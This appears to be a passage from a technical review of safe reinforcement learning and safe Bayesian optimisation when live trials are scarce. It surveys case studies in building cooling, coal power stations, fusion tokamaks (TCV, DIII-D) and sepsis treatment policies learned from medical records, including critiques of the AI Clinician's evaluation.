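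*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the implementations its authors know of replace the valid β with a rule of thumb, usually 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a norm of 10 and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting.

| How SafeOpt set β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (β = 2) | 2,862 |
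| Valid formula, but with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Valid formula with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

The formula was supposed to keep unsafe runs below 1%, or 100 out of 10,000. It did so only with the correct norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an upper bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing a very high bound doesn't solve this, because the algorithm may then classify almost everything as unsafe and stop exploring.

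ActSafe, SOOPER and the sampling method all assume a known bound on the same kind of norm, so the criticism applies to their guarantees too. Fiedler and colleagues did not test these three algorithms, and the counts in the table come from a single function. The versions with neural networks replace the norm with a hand-set penalty, much like the rule of thumb for β.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which bases safety on two quantities that engineers are more likely to know. One is L, the fastest rate at which the score can change as the settings change. The other is E, the largest possible measurement error. After measuring a score y at one setting, LoSBO considers another setting at distance D safe if

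y − E − L × D ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. Suppose the score is 5, the error is at most 1, the rate is at most 2 and the threshold is 0. Every setting within a distance of 2 is then certain to be safe. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try, but its errors can no longer make the choice unsafe.

This works only if L and E are right. If the rate could be as high as 4, a setting at distance 2 might score −4. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that both quantities are unknown in practice and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that physical knowledge or a detailed simulator can supply L, and that practitioners must judge this case by case.

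*PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from the data. But the first trials have to be safe before there is much data. With only a few trials, the guarantee therefore depends heavily on assumed constants that the learner has had little chance to check.

### Few policy changes or few steps

Matsushima and colleagues proposed deployment efficiency as a measure in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020). It suits a different kind of scarcity, in which policy changes are few but each policy may run for many steps. SOOPER instead computes a new policy after every episode, so 200 episodes mean 200 deployments.

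Suppose a learner needs a million steps, each new policy has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty policy causes one collision per 1,000 steps. With five deployments of 200,000 steps, there is about a 5% chance that one policy is faulty, and it would cause about 200 collisions before being replaced. With 1,000 deployments of 1,000 steps, about ten policies are faulty and each causes about one collision. The expected number of collisions is ten either way.

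Reducing deployments makes it practical to review each policy before it runs, because five reviews are much easier to arrange than 1,000. If a review catches half of the faulty policies, it halves the expected harm. Reducing the number of steps lowers the expected harm even without a review, as long as the policies are no more likely to be faulty.

### Learning within a fixed network

Some systems adapt during live trials without changing their networks. A network trained on many earlier histories of actions and results chooses each new action based on the system's own history on the current task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such a system can also learn to stay within a cost limit, which the paper calls a "budget".

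The training histories came from a teacher that searched for a hidden goal, exploring more when more of its cost allowance remained. In one set of histories, every episode began with the largest allowance, while in the other the starting allowance varied. For DarkRoom, one of the test tasks, which uses a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, Kwon and colleagues divided the possible combinations of remaining allowance and reward still to collect into 400 cells. The histories with the fixed starting allowance covered 179 cells, and those with varied allowances covered all 400.

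The fixed-allowance histories rarely showed what to do when little allowance was left. Systems trained on them earned 0.12 to 0.17 fewer points per episode in DarkRoom and caused about 0.8 more units of harm per episode, or about 40 units over a 50-episode test. Both groups had the same number of live trials, so the extra harm came from gaps in the earlier data.

The results were less clear on the other four tasks. Varied allowances raised the reward in nearly every case, but DarkRoom and a running task were the only tasks where costs fell for both systems tested.

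One of those systems, A-Lag, becomes more reluctant to take harmful actions after an episode that exceeds the limit. On all five tasks, it broke the limit less often after the first episode, so a user who allowed only one episode would see it at its most harmful. But a system can break the limit less often and still do as much harm. On a task with a four-legged robot, A-Lag exceeded the limit in 18% of episodes, by about 12 units each time. The system without this adjustment exceeded it in 36% of episodes, but by only about 6 units, so the average excess per episode was the same.

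### When fewer trials mean less harm

A system can learn from few trials and do little harm when the useful behaviour lies inside the safe region. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with OPAX on a cart-pole task that gives a reward only near the goal. ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million and broke the safety limit. OPAX spent part of its time in dangerous states that were no use for the task, and ActSafe's safety test kept it out of them. Random exploration was also unsafe and produced a poor model.

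The two goals conflict when the best policy lies outside the region known to be safe. The learner must then use trials to widen that region or accept a worse policy. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies that the learner can reach from its starting point through a continuous series of safe ones. If every route to a better policy passes through unsafe ones, more permitted trials will not help the learner reach it.

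Making trials safer can also justify running more of them. In the introduction's example, each trial caused an expected harm of 0.01, and the best budget for 10,000 later uses was about 855 trials, with a total harm of 25.65. If safe exploration cut the expected harm per trial to 0.001 and each trial remained as informative, the best budget would rise to about 3,970 trials, and the total harm would fall to about 11.9.

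## Trials on real plants: cooling systems, power stations and fusion reactors

Researchers can allow thousands of crashes in a simulator because a simulated crash does no damage, but the owners of real plants rarely allow even one. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that few controllers in this field train on real equipment, and those that do are mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy systems. Controllers for power grids mostly learn in simulators.

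Developers who run live trials add safeguards, such as an old controller that can take over or an operator who can ignore bad advice. These safeguards make trials less dangerous, but they make it harder to tell how safe the learned policy would be without them.

### Learning on a live cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a large amount of testing for a real plant. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-controls company, tested a learning controller at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted about three months, with the new and old controllers alternating daily. The new controller ran each plant for roughly 45 days and made a decision every five minutes, or about 13,000 decisions per plant.

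Its prior was less than a year of logs from the old controller, together with what the engineers and facility managers knew about cooling equipment. Ten neural networks, retrained every day, predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. At each step the controller did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed rules about permitted actions.
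2. It predicted the effects of each combination over the next 15 minutes, allowed a margin equal to the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and discarded any combination that might break a limit.
3. On 95% of steps, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. On the other 5%, it subtracted the standard deviation instead and chose at random, favouring combinations that looked promising.

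At every step, even while exploring, the controller checked limits against the pessimistic end of the networks' predictions. For example, if the water must stay below 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44.5°F, the settings pass when the standard deviation is 0.3°F but fail when it is 0.8°F. On one step in 20, the controller explored by using the optimistic end of the predictions for energy use, which made about 650 exploratory decisions at each site.

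This filter works only if the predictions respond correctly to the settings. At first they hardly responded, because the old controller's logs varied so little. The engineers discovered the problem by changing one input at a time and comparing the prediction with what experts expected. For example, running an extra chiller when a building needs little cooling should waste energy. They turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also cut the sensor readings from 176 to 50, which sometimes increased the average prediction error but made the networks respond better to the settings.

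The networks still failed to learn how the number of water pumps affected energy use. The engineers dealt with this by training only on data from the new controller's live operation, although the old controller's logs were about ten times as large. They suspected that settings in the old logs were too closely correlated for the networks to separate their effects. The data-centre trial described in the introduction led to a similar conclusion about logs from steady operation. The cooling engineers did not test their explanation with a controlled comparison, because changing weather meant each version would have needed its own long run.

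### The old controller as a fallback

The old controller ran the cooling plant by default, and it took over again if the new one exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or if no combination of settings passed the filter. Trane and the engineers could also turn the new controller off whenever its recommendations worried them, and someone at Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. The building's software checked each command and could change an unsafe one before it reached the equipment.

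The engineers used a set of rules based on expert knowledge and past data, instead of the networks, to decide how many chillers to run. They did this because the chillers could be switched on or off no more than once every two hours, to protect the equipment, so a bad choice could last eight times as long as the networks' 15-minute forecast.

The new controller used about 9% less energy than the old one at one site and 13% less at the other. To make the comparison fair, the engineers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The new controller stayed within its limits about as often as the old one. Its savings grew during the test shown in the published results, but this is weak evidence about the value of further trials because the growth may have come from better predictions, software fixes or cooler weather.

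Live operation also revealed mistakes in the safety limits. The facility managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write down every limit mathematically. Some of the limits they supplied contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited settings that the old controller used. The engineers and Trane relaxed these limits after examining both controllers' decisions.

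The controller also adapted to a faulty thermometer. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main pipe to 45°F. This saved energy and was harmless as long as the main sensor was right. If the main sensor had read 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm, and no violation would have been recorded.

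### Power stations with no trials during learning

In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained controllers for coal-fired power stations without live trials, using one to two years of records from each generating unit, usually one to two million time steps. They left out very old records because equipment wears out or changes. The system then advised the operators of four stations in China on how to adjust coal, air and water to burn the coal more completely.

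The records fed a learned simulator whose structure followed the stages of the plant, from grinding the coal to producing steam. The policy trained on a mixture of real and simulated steps, and two checks limited its use of the simulator's mistakes. One check added small random errors to the simulator's inputs and discarded a simulated step if the prediction changed too much. The other estimated how closely the step resembled the recorded data. If its score p fell below a threshold l, the reward r became

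r / (1 + κ × (l − p))

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. Steps that resemble the records keep their full reward, so the policy can still combine familiar actions in ways that the operators never tried.

Zhan and colleagues compared different thresholds on a simulated running robot. A lenient check on the simulator's sensitivity worked better with varied records, and a strict one with narrow records. Nobody could test many policies on a power station to find the right threshold.

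On the real plants, a screen displayed the recommended settings and an operator applied them. Most of the published tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, and one lasted about two hours. In three tests at the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points. At Langfang, it rose by up to 0.56, 0.65 and 0.51 points. A half-point gain on a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

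The method of measurement probably exaggerates the efficiency gains. Each figure compares the best moment of a test with its start, and there was no comparison with an operator working without the advice. If efficiency only fluctuated at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average. However, other measurements suggest that combustion did improve. In one test the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%, and in another the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C.

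Zhan and colleagues report that the system operated safely at all four stations. The tests provide limited evidence about the policy itself, because it acted on the plant only through an experienced operator. They were also too short to reveal slow damage, such as extra wear on a boiler. The designers planned to retrain the policy on new records every few months. This would let it adapt to gradual changes in the equipment but would not warn anyone about a sudden one.

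### Nine shots on the TCV reactor

Fusion experiments allow much less real-world testing. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Each run, called a pulse or shot, lasts only seconds in the machines described here. A disruption is a sudden loss of control over the plasma, which can damage the machine. The danger grows with the plasma's electric current and stored energy, so operators reduce both at the end of a shot, in a stage called the rampdown. The rampdown can itself cause a disruption because it pushes the plasma towards several limits at once.

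Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, designed rampdowns for a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained a model on 311 past pulses. Only five pulses in their records came from the high-performance conditions they wanted to control, and none of those five included a complete rampdown. Earlier models built from neural networks alone had often needed thousands of pulses.

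The model used physics to make up for some of the missing data. It started from equations for the energy and particles that enter and leave the plasma, and neural networks filled in the parts that were hard to calculate. One network corrected the formula for how long the plasma holds its energy, but could change the result by at most 25% in either direction. If the formula was roughly right, a wrong correction could therefore add only a limited error to the prediction.

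Reinforcement learning then searched for a good plan inside this model, which could simulate about 10,000 rampdowns per second. Training randomly varied the starting conditions and many of the model's assumptions, and penalised a plan if more than 5% of the simulated rampdowns crossed one of the chosen limits. This produced a fixed schedule for the current, heating power and plasma shape, which the engineers programmed into the reactor's existing control system. Because the schedule was fixed, the learned policy could not react during a shot.

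The experiment had nine shots:

- The first reached the targets for current and energy before the plasma disrupted, but its position was poorly controlled because of an old software fault.
- The team spent the next two shots finding and fixing the fault.
- The fourth ended in a disruption when the plasma moved vertically out of control.
- The last five all ended at low current and low stored energy. Two of them began with a current about 20% higher than before.

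The fourth shot is the clearest example in these cases of a live trial exposing an error in a prior. The plan was stable when the gap between the plasma and the inner wall was exactly as intended. A small error in that gap made the plasma's vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. Training had not included such errors, so the search was not set up to avoid plans that were sensitive to them.

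The team added gap errors to the simulations and trained again. The new plan shrank the plasma less, keeping it closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilise it. A later shot had similar gap errors without the surge in instability. With no gap error, the old plan was more stable than the new one, so a search that assumed perfect control would still have selected it. The team could estimate the typical size of the errors from past shots, but learned how much they mattered from the disruption.

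Wang and colleagues retrained the model and the plan four times during the experiment, and each round took less than ten hours on a single graphics processor. After the last round, the plan could start reducing the current immediately, while earlier plans had to wait for the plasma to become less dense. Retraining between shots made the rampdown faster and more stable. It also gave people time to examine each failure before the next trial, which they would not have with a system that updates itself continuously.

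### Success at a higher current

The two shots at higher current tested whether the model could predict slightly beyond its data. The current rose from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes, and the records contained no rampdowns from those conditions. The team made its predictions for the plasma before the shots and published them alongside the measurements.

In one of the two shots, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range. The other began with an instability that the model did not include, and the plasma also lost some of its heating when a particle beam failed. The plasma moved further outside the predicted range but did not disrupt, which Wang and colleagues call fortunate. The shot is therefore evidence that the plan had some margin for error, but it does not show that the model predicted the problem.

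Experience at the Joint European Torus (JET), a much larger tokamak in England, shows why a small increase in current is a serious test. When operators raised the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes, the share of shots that disrupted rose from about 20% to about 50%. Most disruptions in that campaign happened as the shots were ending.

The contrast with TCV is encouraging but weak evidence. The machines and plasmas were different, and even a plan with a 50% chance of disruption would succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. By the formula in the section on proof of safety, all five clean shots together cannot rule out a failure rate of 45%. The shots also did not repeat a single test, because the team changed both the plan and the current along the way.

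Statistical tests gave mixed results because there were so few shots. The experimental shots ended with significantly less stored energy than five earlier high-performance shots. The improvement in current was significant only if the two shots spent on the software fault were left out. Wang and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and because the condition of a tokamak changes between experiments.

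A disruption at TCV does far less damage than one in a power-producing reactor would, so the harm per trial in the introduction's sum is low. Each trial also improves a method that might later run on more dangerous machines. Wang and colleagues propose that operators start new reactors at low performance and raise it gradually, retraining the model as they go, so that each step requires only a small extrapolation. This works only if the model can learn from the milder shots what will matter at the next level. The model still leaves out some effects that they identify as important causes of disruptions, such as the build-up of impurities.

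### A large record at DIII-D

The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego had far more data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on about 18,000 past shots. It had to adjust how fast the plasma rotates at every distance from its centre, which affects the plasma's stability. The researchers used no physics simulator because they doubted that existing ones were accurate enough for this task.

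They instead trained an ensemble of 25 models on different samples of the records. They trained the final policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, inside one randomly chosen model at a time. This method had no explicit penalty for uncertainty, but a plan that relied on an error in one model would tend to fail in others. It protects only against errors that the models do not share.

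PPO tracked the target rotation better than the 12 other methods. Its average error was 29.5, compared with 36.5 for imitating past actions and 80.8 for CQL, one of the pessimistic algorithms from the earlier simulation experiments. Sonker and colleagues concluded that conservative penalties made the policies too cautious for this task.

However, EDAC and MOBILE, which also penalise uncertainty, had errors of 32.1 and 33.0, close to PPO's. All the scores also came from the learned models, with conditions from three past shots, so none of the conservative policies ran on the reactor. PPO was tested in the same 25 models it had trained in, although the test averaged their predictions instead of choosing one.

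Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, built a larger comparison from DIII-D data and got a different ranking. They used one group of models to generate new records, and each method that used a simulator had to learn its own from those records. They then tested the policies in the models that had generated the records, on 300 shots kept out of training. The table shows the average rotation errors in both studies. The two columns use different sets of shots, so only the rankings are comparable.

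| Method | Three shots, tested in the models used for training | 300 shots, tested in separate models |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| EDAC | 32.1 | 13.3 |
| MOBILE | 33.0 | 26.9 |
| Imitation | 36.5 | 17.8 |
| RAMBO | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| CQL | 80.8 | 13.6 |
| MOPO | 84.6 | 8.7 |

MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions, went from second-worst of the 13 methods to better than PPO. It also beat PPO at controlling density, temperature and pressure, though only narrowly on density. One possible reason is that a penalty for model errors helps little when the same models are used for training and testing, but becomes useful when the policy has to work in a system that differs from its training model, as it must on a real reactor. This can't be the whole explanation, because MOBILE also penalises uncertain predictions and fell from third place to last.

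The larger study still tested no policies on the reactor, and its records were cleaner than real ones because models had generated them. Together, the two studies give little reason to favor or avoid caution in general, and they show how much a ranking can depend on how a simulation is set up.

### Three live shots with different sensors

The live test of the first DIII-D policy was one reported shot. The team based the shot on an earlier one with stable, well-understood conditions, and gave the policy control after the plasma had reached its main operating phase. When the target changed, the policy adjusted the particle beams, gas and microwave heating. The plasma's rotation moved in the right direction but stayed off target by a steady amount.

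The plasma's rotation near its centre also jumped suddenly. Sonker and colleagues looked for two known kinds of instability and found no clear evidence of either. The rotation later returned towards its target without any action from the controller. So even with a model trained on 18,000 shots, the team was unprepared for something that happened in the first live test, although the jump did no reported harm.

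The team attributes much of the steady error to a difference in sensor data. The models had learned from smooth measurements reconstructed after each shot, while the live controller received faster and noisier estimates. When the team repeated the shot in simulation with the smooth measurements, the policy followed its target much more closely. The size of the record could not solve this problem, because nearly all of it consisted of reconstructed measurements that the live controller would never receive.

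Sonker, Hu and colleagues later described a remedy in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026). They used about 5,000 shots with both kinds of measurement to train a network to turn the smooth data into imitations of the noisy estimates. They then trained the policy on these imitations. In simulated tests with noisy signals, this reduced the total penalty for rotation errors from 1,032 to 405.

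The team also gave the policy a summary of what had happened earlier in the shot, so that it could distinguish situations that looked alike at a single moment. They then tested the policies in a model with a different design, to check whether they were exploiting errors in the original kind. The summary reduced the rotation penalty by 22% in the original models but by only 7% in the new one. Three simpler ways of providing memory or timing had also helped in the original models, but in the new one all three did worse than no memory at all. Testing in a second model can therefore reveal some false improvements without using up a live shot.

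The new policy ran on the reactor twice. In the rotation test, its typical error was about 20% of the average target. In the temperature test it was 52%, and the plasma stayed too hot. The temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took control, which made the task harder. Sonker and colleagues present the two runs as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence of an improvement.

The rotation test began with a large spike in the measurements, which the team attributes mainly to the sensors. The policy reduced one of the beams in response, and the rotation fell too far. The policy had learned to cope with ordinary noise, but its training did not include sensor or equipment failures. Both the microwave heating and the beams had malfunctioned during the earlier test session, so such failures are a normal part of running the reactor.

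Replanning at every step helped Google's data-centre controller compensate for errors in its model, but it was too slow for the fusion reactor. The reactor needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, and processing the measurements takes about half of that time. The best planner the team tested took 42 milliseconds, while the learned policy took 0.29. At this speed, the controller has to rely more on what it learned beforehand, and no operator could check each command as the power-station operators did.

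### Safeguards and unpublished failures

A clean record at these plants reflects the safeguards as well as the AI's policy, because the old controller can take over at the cooling plants and operators can refuse recommendations at the power stations. Suppose a safeguard stops nine out of ten dangerous commands and a plant has one accident in 1,000 days. Removing the safeguard because of that record might lead to ten accidents over the same period. To judge the policy separately, developers would need to examine every takeover and every refused recommendation, just as car makers must count the crashes that a test driver prevents.

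Selective publication can distort the record further. Suppose 20 teams each test a controller in five shots, and every shot has a 20% chance of failure. About a third of the teams will have no failures. If only those teams publish, readers will see around 33 successful shots and no failures. That would seem to rule out a failure rate above 9%, although the real rate is 20%.

Nobody knows how strong this effect is for learning controllers on real plants. The published cases do include failures. The TCV team described its disruption in detail, and the DIII-D team reported a jump it could not explain. But both failures came from research machines, where learning from failed shots is part of the work. A company whose controller damages a boiler or shuts down a hospital's cooling has less reason to publish what happened.

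The choice of plants also limits what we can learn from these trials about more dangerous plants. Developers got permission because mistakes would be tolerable or somebody could step in. Where neither is true, there may be no live trials, and the evidence has to come from records of what people have already done.

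## Medical records: treatment policies that cannot be tried on patients

Hospitals hold detailed records of past patients, but a learning system cannot try out treatments on new ones. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers do not want to experiment with patients' lives until they have evidence that a new policy may be better than current practice. That evidence has to come from the records of patients whose doctors used their own judgement to treat them.

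Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat these patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Practice varies widely because nobody knows exactly how much of each a given patient needs, or when.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

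A common way to estimate a new policy's value is importance sampling, which gives extra weight to recorded patients whom doctors happened to treat as the policy would have. The weight of patient n is

wₙ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where the product runs over all of the patient's treatment decisions, π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a | s) is the probability that the doctors do. The policy's estimated value is

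V̂ = (1/N) × Σ wₙ × Rₙ

where N is the number of patients and Rₙ is patient n's outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death.

Suppose doctors made 15 treatment decisions for each of 1,000 patients, choosing the new policy's action with probability 0.8 each time. The policy always picks a single action, so a record with even one disagreement gets a weight of zero. Only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, of the records match throughout, which leaves about 35 patients with a weight of about 28 each. If 28 of the 35 survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If all 1,000 records had matched, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. If doctors chose the policy's action only half the time, about one record in 33,000 would match throughout.

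Weights are often unequal, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would be about as informative:

ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

The effective sample size (ESS) of 35 patients is 35 if their weights are equal, but only 1.8 if one patient has a weight of 100 and the others have weights of 1. Large datasets can have the same problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study based on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, reports an ESS of 93.6 for one learned policy on 44,894 patients. That is 0.21% of those patients, and a common rule of thumb requires at least 10%.

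### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed the AI Clinician, an early and prominent policy for treating sepsis, from records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units elsewhere in the United States (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

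Komorowski and colleagues divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and used 48 variables to assign each period to one of 750 states. The policy could choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, then computed the policy with the highest expected score in the resulting model. To keep the policy close to normal practice, they left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training records.

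On the other hospitals' data, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Taken literally, and ignoring the small discount for later outcomes, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

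### What the critics found

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, had applied similar methods to the same Boston database a few months earlier. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had any weight in the evaluation of the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

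The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contained no similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had almost no evidence about minimal treatment and rated it above the aggressive treatments, which had poor recorded outcomes. Theory predicts this kind of overconfidence when data are scarce.

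Standard checks did not reliably expose such errors. A model learned from the records estimated the new policy's value at about 70 points, but saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 at the usual length of stay. One form of importance sampling ranked a policy of never treating anyone above the doctors' care, because the only patients whose care matched that policy were those who had needed neither treatment.

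Gottesman and colleagues also plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but policies that recommended random doses or no treatment produced similar curves, so the pattern is not good evidence for the learned policy. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, which is enough to create the pattern. The AI Clinician's evidence about matching doses is open to the same objection.

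Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs had also outscored the doctors in most versions of the AI Clinician's own evaluation. They argued that importance sampling barely tests a policy on difficult cases, because a dying patient's record gets almost no weight if the policy would have treated that patient differently.

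To keep every record in use, the AI Clinician's evaluation gave the recommended action a 99% chance and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. But if doctors choose the recommended action 80% of the time and one alternative 20% of the time, a single departure from the recommendation still cuts a record's weight about 600-fold.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version using data from 5,366 patients. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They objected to the four-hour periods as well. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same period, the average may look normal, and the system may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

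In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) said that this version used a different model and that one patient's chart proved nothing about their own model. They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that their policy's score was raised in the same way, because the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

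That last figure is evidence that the policy does not recommend unheard-of treatments, but it is less reassuring about a whole stay. If doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time, they will match the policy on three decisions in a row in only about one record in 8,000. Komorowski and colleagues said that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed testing on new patients. A later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's advice affected prescribing decisions.

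### Scarcity and confounding

Some of these problems come from having too few records of the treatment. Others come from confounding, where something influences both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. In the invented example below, a drug reduces deaths in both mild and severe cases, but doctors use it mainly in severe ones.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
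|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 4 of 50 died (8%) | 45 of 450 died (10%) |
| Severe cases | 180 of 450 died (40%) | 25 of 50 died (50%) |
| All | 184 of 500 died (37%) | 70 of 500 died (14%) |

If the records include severity, researchers can compare patients whose illness was similarly severe. Their estimate of the death rate for severe cases without the drug then depends on only 50 patients, so it has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This error comes from having too few records, and 100 times as many would reduce it to about 0.7 points. If the records omit severity, the extra data would only make researchers more certain that the drug more than doubles the death rate.

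Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that a record contains every confounder, so researchers must rely on doctors' knowledge of what influences treatment. Data from other hospitals can show that a policy depends on one hospital's habits. But if doctors everywhere give a drug for reasons they don't record, every hospital's data will be biased in the same direction.

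Even scarcity yields to more records only if doctors sometimes choose the treatment in question for similar patients.

### Penalising unfamiliar treatments

Pessimistic methods deal with scarce data by penalising choices that few records resemble. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a "geometric" form of this penalty to IQL, one of the algorithms from the earlier simulation experiments. The method measures how far each recorded combination of patient and treatment lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The 30% of combinations closest to their neighbours carry no penalty. For the rest, the method subtracts more from the reward as the distance grows. This should make the policy less likely to leave the sickest patients untreated, since few records resemble that choice. But the penalty doesn't account for why doctors chose a treatment, so it cannot correct confounding.

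Wanjari tested the method only on the Boston database. In the last few decisions of each patient's stay, the penalty raised the policy's agreement with doctors from 75% to 86%. Over all decisions, however, agreement fell from 69% to 64%, and the recommended doses moved further from those the doctors gave. Agreement is also a poor measure of benefit, because a policy that copied doctors perfectly would save no more patients than the doctors do. The evidence that the new policy improves on the doctors is a small difference in estimated value, and the estimate comes from the same value function that the policy learned from.

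### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) restricted their policy to one yes-or-no decision each hour, whether to add a second drug, vasopressin.

The researchers trained the policy on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on those of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of the test patients, while the policy recommended it for 87%. The policy also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 in actual treatment. After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between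 patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the policy.

The policy was limited to one decision but still departed from normal practice. It recommended vasopressin for at least 5,698 patients who never received it, more than half of the total. The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour periods or gave each part of the reward equal weight.

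Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that an unrecorded confounder would need an association of about 46% with both treatment and death to explain the result. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists antibiotics and control of the infection's source among the missing factors. A team that starts vasopressin early may also be quick with both, and Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may reflect more vigilant care.

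Murray and colleagues also question the reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death but added 1 when the dose of norepinephrine fell, so repeated reductions could outweigh a death. Vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, and the policy could have learned to favour vasopressin partly for that reason.

Other records seemed to support early treatment. In an analysis described in ICU Management & Practice (2025), patients who received vasopressin within six hours had 31% lower odds of death. A smaller study of 155 patients, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), found that irregular heart rhythms were more common after early vasopressin than when doctors withheld it despite high norepinephrine doses. De Nadal warned that confounding could explain the results.

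### Trials on patients

A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning treatments by chance rather than by a doctor's judgement. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes one. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reached 0.4. Both thresholds were within normal practice, doctors could depart from them, and an independent board reviewed safety every six months. Medicine therefore allows some live trials, but under much tighter limits than a learning algorithm would have if it explored freely.

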